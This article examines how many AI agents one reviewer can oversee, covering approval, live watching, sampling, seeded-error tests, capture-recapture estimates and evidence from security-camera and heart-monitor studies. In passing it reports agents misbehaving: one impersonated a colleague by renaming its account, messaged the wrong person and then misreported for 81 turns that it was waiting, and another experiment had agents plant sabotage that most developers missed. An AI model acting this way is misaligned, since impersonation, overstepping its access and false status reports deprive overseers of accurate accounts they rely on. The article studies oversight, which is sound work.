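# How many AI agents one person can oversee

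## What overseeing many agents involves

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little or no human input between steps. For example, an agent asked to fix a fault in a program may read dozens of files, edit several, run the tests and submit the result. Organisations that use agents usually keep people in charge of them for safety, legal or quality-control reasons, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. One person can start many agents at once, so organisations have to decide how many people they need to oversee them.

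The problem of overseeing automated systems predates AI agents. Cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science, emerged in the early 1980s as computers took over the control of dangerous equipment. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) explains its main idea, that automation changes people's work and doesn't simply reduce it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system can do alone, the more its operator's skill and awareness decay, until the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents, and that governance frameworks rarely address whether a person can do what the frameworks require.

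### Terms

A reviewer is a person whose job is to check, approve, monitor or correct what agents do. The oversight ratio is the number of agents per reviewer on duty. A company with 90 agents and nine reviewers working in three equal shifts has three reviewers on duty at a time, so its ratio is 30 to 1. Load is the amount of agent activity a reviewer must cover in a given time, however many agents produce it.

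Two further quantities describe how well the checking works. Coverage is the share of all agent activity that a person examines. The catch rate is the share of serious errors in the examined items that the reviewer detects. They can come apart completely: a reviewer may look at everything and notice little, or look at very little and miss almost nothing in it. What an organisation ultimately cares about is the overall catch rate, the share of all serious errors that a person detects. If reviewers pick their items at random, then

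overall catch rate = coverage × catch rate.

Reviewers who examine a random quarter of the work and detect 80% of the serious errors in it catch, on average, 20% of all serious errors, because a random quarter of the work contains, on average, a quarter of the errors. They may catch considerably more if they choose items that look risky instead.

A fixed number of reviewers can raise coverage by spending less time on each item, but beyond some point they will start to miss things they would otherwise have seen.

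### Five kinds of oversight

Under the strictest arrangement, the agent stops before each action that could do damage, such as deleting a file or making a payment, and a person approves or refuses it. This puts every such action under review before it can do harm, but each review adds to the person's workload, and the agent sits idle until they answer. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the approver has to assess each action as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended results, and keep in mind the agent's goals, its plan and everything it has done so far. Users tend instead to approve one prompt after another and stop paying close attention, a habit called approval fatigue.

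A person can also watch live and intervene when something looks wrong. The agent no longer waits, but the watcher has to follow a stream of written reasoning, tool calls, plans and messages between agents that arrives faster than anyone can properly read it. The moment that matters may also be brief. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It opened the user administation page, renamed the account it was logged in with to "Alex Turner", and sent its question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, so a watcher who missed the renaming would afterwards have seen only an agent waiting.

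Responding only when an agent asks is, in theory, a lighter duty, and it is roughly how robotaxi companies staff their remote-assistance centres. Reviewers spend time only on cases that an agent brings to them, but they must first work out what has been happening in each one. Questions can also pile up. A turn is the time an agent works before handing back to its user. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and the median was much shorter, according to an Anthropic study quoted by the website Ftrain. The figure dates from early 2026, and agents can now run for far longer. Even so, if twenty agents each stop every 40 minutes, their reviewer will have to respond every two minutes on average.

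The more serious weakness is that an agent has to notice that it is in trouble before it can ask. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A deviation was flagged in only 31% of the runs. The sample includes only failures, so it leaves out any run that a timely question rescued, and an AI model annotated the runs. Even so, the results give little reason to rely on agents' questions as the only safeguard.

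Reviewers who check finished work can take their time and choose when to do it, and most software teams have long reviewed code written by people this way. But this catches mistakes late. In the same failed runs, the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and a visible symptom was another 67% of the run. By then the agent has built a good deal on the mistake, and any messages it has sent can't be taken back. The finished product may also show little about how it was made. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter crashed the agent coordinating the others, and the surrounding software then put out a final answer that no agent had produced. Reviewers also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

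When there is too much finished work to read, reviewers can check a sample. They can then examine each sampled item properly, and if the sample is random, the organisation can estimate how common serious errors are in the rest. Sampling is weak protection, because work outside the sample goes through unseen. It makes most sense for work that can be repaired later, and much less for payments or deletions.

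An organisation will probably combine several of these, for example by having a person approve every payment but check only a sample of routine edits. Someone with too much of any of this work will start to leave parts of it out, as overstretched nurses do when they leave out what researchers call missed care.

### Why the number of agents is a poor measure of load

The number of agents a person oversees doesn't show how much work there is to check, because one agent may take ten actions a day and another ten thousand. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the researcher Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a machine can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need 200 hours to read it all, or more than a month of full-time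 work.

In September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 agents to a proof that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The proof has been checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement expresses what the mathematicians meant, but checking that one statement would take no longer if the number of agents doubled. Carlini's 16 agents could easily take more work to review than OpenAI's 10,000.

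Counting actions is an improvement, but it is still incomplete. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent itself. Wang and colleagues also point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long record may reflect an agent's errors more than the size of its task. They excluded seven records longer than 200,000 characters from their study because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass".

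A usable measure of load therefore has to start with what a person must examine and how many minutes each item takes. For an approver, that means the number of requests per hour and how long each one should take to review, while for someone checking finished code, it means the number and size of the changes. The oversight ratio is convenient because agents and people are easy to count. It is a fair substitute for load as long as the agents do similar work at a similar pace, but there is no reason to expect a ratio that works for one kind of task to work for another.

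### The scale in 2026

Until recently, most agents in commercial use did only a little work before a person stepped in. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners and included 20 in-depth case studies, found that 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work. These findings are probably still a better guide to ordinary businesses than anything that happens inside an AI company, but the AI companies show how many agents one person can oversee.

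In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ran a project to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean. A small team launched the run, but Anthropic reports that the mathematical input from people was limited to occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, about what to do next. Reading the proof at one line a second, six hours a day, would take about 600 days. Nobody had to read it, because Lean checked it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* also lists two independent checking programs.

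Agents did some of the supervision too, usually checking that a statement was true as written before others began work on it. This caught several false statements early. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The run succeeded after the team moved to a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. One researcher could direct dozens of agents here because a machine could verify every step. Most of the work that organisations give to agents lacks such verification.

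According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), roughly 950 agents took part in the search for new enzymes that Anthropic announced in September, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", as the company put it. They found an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, with a layout resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search lasted 21 hours, according to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). If all the agents ran throughout, that comes to about 20,000 agent-hours, or some ten years of one person's working time. Evaluating the result has taken longer, and reading the agents' logs would not have settled whether the find was new. In early October the system's function was still unknown, and a Copenhagen biologist said that his team had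 been studying the same enzymes for four years.

The third case is everyday office work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by monitoring agents and building tools to see what they are doing, which the study calls "meta-work". *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, and that agents were waiting for a person for 80% of the elapsed time in sessions.

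The six-to-one ratio compares hours and is not an oversight ratio, since most of these employees have other work and are not formal reviewers. The 22% is a share of sessions, which may differ considerably from the share of a person's day. Anthropic also sells these agents, and its staff use them more heavily than almost anyone else. The company concludes from the time agents spend waiting that human attention is now the bottleneck for what they can produce. Hochstein objects that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. For oversight, the objection seems right, because an agent waiting while somebody reads its work carefully is not obviously a problem.

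Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of millions of interactions, concludes that effective oversight will require new infrastructure for monitoring agents after release. Anthropic's later *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a public measure of how well agents' actions are overseen.

### A worked example

The calculations from here on use an invented company. It runs 200 agents, which together make 4,000 changes a day to its software and records. Of these changes, 1%, or 40 a day, contain a serious error, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. A careful review of one change takes 6 minutes, and each reviewer has 6 hours a day for reviewing after meetings, breaks and other work. A real company could look up or time most of these numbers, but it would know the error rate, and how many of the 40 errors its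 reviewers were finding, only if it set out to measure them.

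## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Suppose reviewers at the invented company examine a random 1,000 of the day's 4,000 changes and report four serious errors. If 1% of changes contain a serious error, the sample had about ten, and the reviewers caught 40% of them. If only 0.5% do, the sample had about five, and the reviewers caught 80%. The company can't tell which catch rate is right because it knows only how many errors the reviewers found. It needs to find out before it sets an oversight ratio, or it won't be able to tell whether giving each reviewer more agents has made the checking worse.

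### Records that look like a catch rate

The number of errors found can fall because agents are making fewer mistakes or because reviewers have stopped looking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers code changes at 224 organisations, found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had dropped by roughly half since early 2024. The paper treats this as a sign of reduced attention, which is plausible, but better code would also attract fewer comments.

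*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) comes closer to measuring a catch rate. It traces corrections in three experiments that one person ran with a team of agents, and reports that the person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the worker agents' errors. The person's real catch rate was probably lower, because a log of corrections leaves out any error that everyone missed.

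Approval logs are even less informative. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users click through by reflex, but it also notes that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a perfectly attentive user might also approve 97% of them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The company's logs can't show what share of errors reviewers caught. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals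 may have followed a careful reading, but the logs don't record which. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, but that figure leaves out mistakes nobody noticed.

Reviewers' confidence is no better a guide to whether they caught an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in agent-written code and asked people how confident they were in the finished work. In 34 of the 43 cases where someone failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

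### Seeded errors

The direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant a known number of errors in the real work and count how many the reviewers find. Airports have done this for at least two decades with threat image projection, which adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the threat was projected. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The system records every hit and miss, and European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold.

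Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of these records from one European airport, covering 1.2 million projected images and 728 screeners. The airport projected threats onto 2.9% of bags. It drew on two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

The researchers then compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher hit rates on the projected images also found more of the real items. The odds of finding a real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in that hit rate. Hit rates on projected images can therefore help identify which screeners are better at finding real threats, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find. Screeners found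 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for projected images.

To do the same with agents' work, a company first has to decide what counts as an error, and people can disagree about that. For *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had people label 125 agent actions as risky or not, with the sample weighted towards difficult cases. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Several experts should therefore judge each seed separately before it is used, and the company should discard any they dispute. However, the disputed seeds are probably also the subtle ones, so removing them makes the test easier than the job.

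The company can make seeds by taking correct changes that agents have made and adding errors from past incidents, in roughly the proportions in which those errors occur. Each seed should reach the reviewer through the usual queue, with an agent's name, the usual explanation and passing tests. The company inserts the seeds at random and keeps a list that the reviewers can't see. It also has to make sure that a seed does no harm if someone approves it. In an experiment on permission prompts, Anthropic changed only the text that people saw, so nothing dangerous ran whatever they answered. With finished code, somebody has to withdraw each seed as soon as the reviewer has decided.

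A seed counts as caught only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault, because a rejection for some other reason is luck. The company should also count false alarms, which are sound items that reviewers flag as errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every seed. The airport couldn't count false alarms because its system reported only totals for real bags that screeners rejected, and many of those bags broke the rules on liquids or electronics.

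### How many seeds it takes

The number of seeds depends on how precise the answer has to be. For a catch rate p and a margin of error d, at 95% confidence,

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

With p at 0.8 and d at 0.08, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0064, or 96. If reviewers catch about 80% of 96 seeded errors, their true catch rate for that kind of error is probably between 72% and 88%. Halving the margin to 4 points requires four times as many seeded errors, or 384.

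A reviewer at the invented company can examine 60 changes a day. If 2% of those are seeds, one reviewer sees an average of 1.2 seeds a day and needs 80 working days to see 96, while ten reviewers together need eight. The company can measure a team in a couple of weeks, but measuring one person takes about four months, and by then the agents may be running on a different model.

Ranking individuals takes longer still. Buser and colleagues found that each screener needed between 93 and 189 projected images, depending on the half-year, before differences in score mostly reflected differences in ability (a reliability of 0.7). They recommend a higher reliability, ideally above 0.9, when a result has consequences for the individual. Reaching 0.9 took between 357 and 728 images, and no screener had seen enough images to reach it in the last half-year they studied.

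Comparing two oversight ratios also takes more seeds than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, a company needs about 290 seeds at each ratio. A smaller test could easily miss a large difference between the ratios.

All of these figures assume that the seeded errors vary. Seeding the same mistake 96 times would give a precise estimate of how often reviewers catch that mistake, but almost no information about how often they catch others.

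### Double review

The alternative is to use the errors already present. Two people examine the same items without seeing each other's findings, and the company records which errors each found alone and which both found. It can then use the overlap to estimate the total number of errors. This method is called capture-recapture, after the way ecologists count wild animals by catching some, marking them, and checking how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

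Say that A finds 30 serious errors, B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. A has found 18 of B's 24, which is 75%. If B's errors are a fair sample of all the errors, A has found 75% of those too, and

estimated total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40.

By the same reasoning, B's catch rate is 18 out of 30, or 60%. Together the two reviewers found 36 different errors, which leaves about four that neither saw. The Chapman estimator, a version corrected for small numbers, gives an estimated total of 39.8 errors, so the correction hardly matters here.

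The estimate is reliable only if the errors B found are a fair sample of all the errors. Suppose there are another 20 errors that neither reviewer could have spotted, perhaps because both rely on the agent's summary of what it did. Their lists don't change, so the formula still gives 40 errors and A still appears to catch 75%, when there are actually 60 and A has caught half of them.

This can happen even when reviewers have some chance of catching every error. Suppose there are 100 errors, half easy and half hard, and two reviewers working independently each catch 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 55 errors. Both find about 42.5 of the same errors, almost all of them easy, so the formula estimates a total of 55 × 55 / 42.5, or 71 errors. Each reviewer therefore appears to catch 77% of the errors instead of the actual 55%.

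Software engineers have known about this bias since at least 1995, when *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* found that capture-recapture underestimates the faults that remain. They had begun using the method on code inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared several versions and concluded that none is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate cases of a disease from two registers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* explains that the same hospital doctors often supply both registers, and recommends using at least three sources.

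Few companies will pay four people to check the same change. With two reviewers, it is safest to treat the estimated catch rate as an upper limit, unless they deliberately look for different things. A low estimate is believable, but a high one may only mean that both reviewers miss the same errors.

Double review also takes a lot of time when errors are rare. The invented company has 40 serious errors a day among 4,000 changes, so A and B would each have to read for 400 hours to produce the lists in the example. Reviewing 96 seeds takes less than ten hours, though writing realistic ones will take longer. Double review makes more sense for a small set of risky changes where errors are common. Unlike seeding, it can also find kinds of error that nobody had thought of.

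### What people catch when they check agents

In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent to write six short functions. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it contained a fault that made the provided checks fail. In the other two it contained a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

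Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In four more cases someone noticed the defect but didn't manage to fix it, so the catch rate was about 45%. Results varied widely across the six tasks, but participants' confidence reflected little of this variation.

| What the code had to do | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
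| List who attended each class | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Show each machine's current status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

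In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the required minimum, but the checks were often generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those the participant looked at the evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. Time spent was a better sign than confidence of whether a participant had fixed the defect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The six beginners fixed 17% of the defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups are small.

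*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and the agent and its user got the answer wrong in ten of twelve attempts. Most often, the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated it, which only half of the people affected noticed. In a simpler task, ordering a pizza, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, but there were only two. A second reviewer working from the same log would very likely have made the same mistake.

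The second study tested three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Several people who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

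In the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements into a full interface and compared it with the original, this time balancing the tasks. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%. Based on the published figures, however, people appear to have caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole improvement came from no longer rejecting correct ones. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident in it with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. A company that tracked only overall accuracy, or asked its reviewers which interface they trusted, would have wrongly concluded that the new one caught more errors.

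In the largest test, Anthropic had a vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each tester's session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic published the result to support replacing such prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "yes". Still, *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that an agent had put into their code.

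These catch rates vary too much for a company to use one of them as its own estimate. The 80% in the worked calculations is higher than people managed in any of the experiments. Trained reviewers with enough time for each item might reach it, but a company shouldn't assume that its own reviewers do until it has tested them.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows what happens to the catch rate when a person takes on more agents. The aquarium study gave everyone three tasks at once and had no single-task group for comparison. No published experiment appears to have assigned people different numbers of agents and measured the share of errors they caught.

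The closest study is by Long and colleagues, in which 16 developers supervised several coding agents with and without a special dashboard. With the dashboard, they completed 63% more work per unit of time in short tasks and ran on average one more agent at their busiest moment, but they didn't feel more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. However, the developers chose how many agents to run, and the study measured output and how people felt about the work. Turan's curve, in which safety rises and then falls as more decisions go to a person, comes from a model that assumes reviewers tire, and Turan presents it as a reason to run a study on people. A review of the field, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), argues that oversight should be judged on what people detect and how well they intervene, and notes that the right threshold has not been established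 for operators with many concurrent agents.

A company can run the experiment itself by switching reviewers between overseeing, say, 20 agents and 40 agents in random order, with the same kinds of work and the same mix of seeds. If ten reviewers together see 12 seeds a day, it would take about ten weeks to reach the 580 seeds needed to detect a ten-point fall in the catch rate. Until somebody publishes such a result, the best evidence comes from studies of people watching other things, such as security cameras and heart monitors.

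### How the measurement goes wrong

Seeds are often too easy. At the airport, the average hit rate on projected images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't separate real improvement from familiarity with repeated images. They also cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of projected images looked unrealistic. Once nearly everyone scores above 90%, the test no longer distinguishes good screeners from average ones, so the researchers advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches that level. The choice of seed can also determine the catch rate measured for errors in agents' work. A company that planted only ignored refunds would have measured a catch rate of about 75%, and one that planted only back-to-back classes would have measured 8%. Reporting the rate for each kind of error is better than relying on the average.

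People also check harder when they suspect a test. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant said they had begun to suspect a trap. Some of the gain may be ordinary learning, but a company that announces a week of testing will probably measure its reviewers when they are more alert than usual.

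Continuous seeding at a low rate is more realistic because it tests reviewers under their normal working conditions. However, it also makes errors more common. If 1% of changes contain real errors, adding seeds at 2% triples the number of errors reviewers encounter, and people are better at spotting things they see often. The measured catch rate therefore holds only while the seeding continues. Instant feedback can also mislead airport screeners, who may conclude that a bag is safe once they learn that the machine did not project a fake threat. This is one reason airports still need covert tests with real objects.

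The hardest problem is that seeds contain only errors that somebody has thought of. In the simulated software company, an agent gave a user account the name of the colleague it was supposed to contact, an error that probably nobody would have planted. When a serious error is discovered another way, such as through a customer's complaint, the company can check whether a reviewer had examined that item and add the new kind of error to its seeds. Until then, its measured catch rate will be too high by an unknown amount. Suppose the invented company's reviewers examine every change and catch 80% of the errors of the kinds they are tested on. If ten of the day's 40 errors are of kinds that nobody has planted and that the reviewers always miss, they will catch 24 of the 40, or 60%.

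## How the catch rate changes as each person watches more

Researchers have compared people watching different numbers of camera feeds, heart monitors and operating rooms. In some studies, people do equally well up to a point and then get much worse, while in others they get a little worse with every addition. A company deciding how many agents each person should oversee needs to know which pattern applies, because only in the first can it add agents up to a limit without lowering the catch rate.

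### Security cameras

In 1973 the psychologists Tickner and Poulton had people watch several camera feeds from a prison at once and report suspicious events. *Looking for trouble* (Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler, 2013) reports that the viewers detected 83% of the events with four feeds, 84% with nine and 64% with 16. The detection rate was about the same with four feeds as with nine, then fell by 20 percentage points with 16.

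If each feed shows one suspicious event during a shift, those rates work out as follows.

| Feeds | Detection rate | Events caught | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| 9 | 84% | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 64% | 10.2 | 5.8 |

The person with 16 feeds misses four times as many events as the person with nine, but also catches more of them. This makes overload easy to mistake for productivity. When someone goes from m feeds to n, the number of events they catch falls only if

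new catch rate < old catch rate × m / n.

Here the break-even detection rate is 84% × 9/16, or about 47%. A manager who judged operators by how many incidents they reported would prefer 16 feeds to nine if operators detected more than 47% of incidents on 16 feeds.

Whether 16 feeds is too many for one person depends partly on whether anyone else would watch seven of them. If nobody would, one person catches 64% of all events by watching all 16 feeds and 47% by watching only nine. Two people with eight feeds each would presumably catch about 84%. The cameras are already installed, but extra agents run only if somebody starts them. So for a company deciding whether to go from nine agents per reviewer to 16, the relevant comparison is usually between 1.4 missed errors and 5.8.

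Three data points are too few to show whether the decline starts at ten feeds or at 15, or whether it is gradual or sudden. Stainer and colleagues cite a later study, by Wallace and others, in which detection also fell as the researchers added town-centre scenes to the display. They also cite interviews in which half of camera operators said they were comfortable with up to four screens at once, and 82% were confident only with 16 or fewer.

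Guidelines for control rooms draw on both kinds of evidence. *Human Factors of CCTV* (Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar, 2012) reviewed these guidelines for a group of Dutch organisations that run camera systems. The most specific guidelines come from Wood and Clarke, who recommend that one person watch no more than nine pictures if there is a lot of movement, or 16 if there is little. The American Public Transportation Association sets a limit of ten screens, or fewer if the screens are busy.

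The limit of nine fits the 1973 results well. The limit of 16 is harder to defend, because people watching 16 feeds missed more than a third of the events. It makes sense only if quiet scenes are much easier to watch. When an operator must scan for targets and detect them reliably, Wood and Clarke instead recommend one active screen, with the others blank until an alarm turns them on. In a related trial, ten traffic operators spotted objects on the hard shoulder more reliably when they checked one picture at a time than when they saw four together, though checking one at a time took somewhat longer. Schreibers and colleagues report many recommendations about screens in general but say that "no hard evidence could be found" for them.

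Control rooms far exceed these limits. In a survey of 11 of them, cited by Stainer and colleagues, each operator was responsible for 27 to 520 cameras. According to research by Gill and others, cited by Schreibers and colleagues, operators with more than about 100 cameras tend to react to reports instead of searching for incidents, and are much less likely to detect an incident themselves. In another control room, three operators shared 1,100 views. After spotting an incident and calling the police, they turned to other cameras without waiting for the police to arrive, because those views would otherwise have gone unwatched for too long.

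Stainer and colleagues tracked the eye movements of two police operators in Dundee for 15 minutes in each of three shifts (morning, afternoon and night). The operators worked in front of a wall of 47 monitors showing footage from around 100 cameras. Both spent more than 90% of every session looking at a single screen on their own desk, where they called up one camera at a time. One of them never looked at the wall in two of the three sessions. They used their knowledge of the city to choose cameras, so they watched nightclubs closely at night and rarely in mid-morning.

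Two operators are too few to generalise from, but their behaviour makes sense. They may well have noticed most of what happened on the camera they had selected, while nobody was looking at most of the others. In the terms used for agents, their coverage had fallen sharply, but their catch rate may have been fine. The change was less extreme at the software company studied by He and colleagues, where people reviewed a smaller share of changes as their load grew. A company that measures the catch rate only on items its reviewers open won't detect this drop in coverage.

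### Heart monitors

Many hospitals employ people to watch the heart rhythms of dozens of patients on screens and call a nurse when something is wrong. The best experiment on load comes from this job. In *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry*, Segall and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 42 technicians and nurses to monitor 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients for four hours. The screens showed real recordings, and participants documented events and made phone calls as they would at work. During the session, a simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood, and the researchers timed how long each participant took to report it.

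Response times rose as the number of patients increased. The researchers had set a target of 20 seconds, and participants with 48 patients missed it significantly more often than those at any of the other four loads. Participants were also worse at recognizing less critical events when they had more patients.

Among the same people, response times got worse across the range, but failures to meet the target stood out only at 48 patients. A fixed target can easily produce this difference. If the typical response time rose from 10 seconds to 13, 16, 19 and then 22 (invented numbers), nearly everyone would be slowing down throughout, but most people would meet a 20-second target until the last step. A company that records only whether a reviewer answered an agent within the time allowed could miss similar slowing.

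The groups were also small, with about eight people at each load, so one more person missing the target raises a group's failure rate by roughly 12 percentage points. The trial could detect a large difference at 48 patients, but it could easily have missed a moderate one between 16 and 40.

The finding has nevertheless come to be used as a threshold. AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, warns that watching more than 40 patients significantly delays the recognition of serious arrhythmias. The survey *Use of Monitor Watchers in Hospitals* (Funk, Ruppel and colleagues, 2016) attributes the same figure to Segall. But 40 was just the highest load tested below the one where failures jumped, and the trial tested nothing in between, such as 44. Response times also rose with load, even though most of the loads tested were at or below 40. Forty therefore makes more sense as an upper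 limit than as a safe load.

Most of the survey's 413 respondents were nurses. Respondents who knew the numbers reported an average of 29 patients per watcher and a maximum that averaged 38 but reached 100 at some hospitals. About two-thirds said watchers worked 12-hour shifts, three times as long as a session in the trial. Three-quarters of those who knew whether their hospital had analysed the effect of using watchers said it hadn't. One nurse commented that watchers usually report obvious alarms but that "trends and subtle changes are usually missed".

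The Cleveland Clinic has published results from a monitoring unit in which one technician covers up to 48 patients, the heaviest load in the trial. The unit took orders to monitor 99,048 patients and sent 410,534 notifications, according to Medical Xpress (2016). Emergency teams went to 3,243 of these patients, 979 of whom had shown a change in heart rhythm or rate within the previous hour. Fierce Healthcare's *Off-site cardiac monitoring activates intervention one hour earlier* reports that the unit correctly notified the team in 772 of those 979 cases, or 79%. This is close to a real catch rate, which few organisations of any kind have. It doesn't show how load affects the catch rate, because there was no comparison group with fewer patients per technician.

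*Effect of Remote Cardiac Monitoring System Design on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias* (Segall, Joines and colleagues, 2022) reports a later study in working hospitals. Researchers staged simulated emergencies in six units at three hospitals, 62 to time the watchers and 128 to time the ward staff. Staff responded more slowly when nurses felt busier, and faster when the monitoring station was on the ward or when the watcher's message went through an intermediary rather than directly to the nurse. Experience made no difference. The researchers also studied the watchers' own workload, but the abstract doesn't list it among the factors that affected response times, and they acknowledge that they had limited ability to separate the factors.

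The result for nurses is relevant to any company whose reviewers pass problems on to someone else. Even if a reviewer has few enough agents to flag an error promptly, the engineer who receives it may have forty other messages to deal with first.

An older study, summarised in *Does Your Telemetry Unit Need a Monitor Watcher*, compared a cardiac unit with and without a dedicated monitor watcher. For nine months a nurse watched all 26 monitors, and for another nine months nobody had that job. About 1,200 patients passed through in each period. Deaths did not differ significantly, but there were fewer cases of sustained ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, while the watcher was there. Deaths are rare enough that a unit of this size might not reveal a real effect, and the ward's own nurses and alarms presumably caught many emergencies anyway. Final outcomes are therefore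 an insensitive measure of a reviewer's performance. Where automated tests or customers catch most serious errors, a company could badly overload its reviewers before its incident count changed.

### Anaesthesiologists supervising several operations

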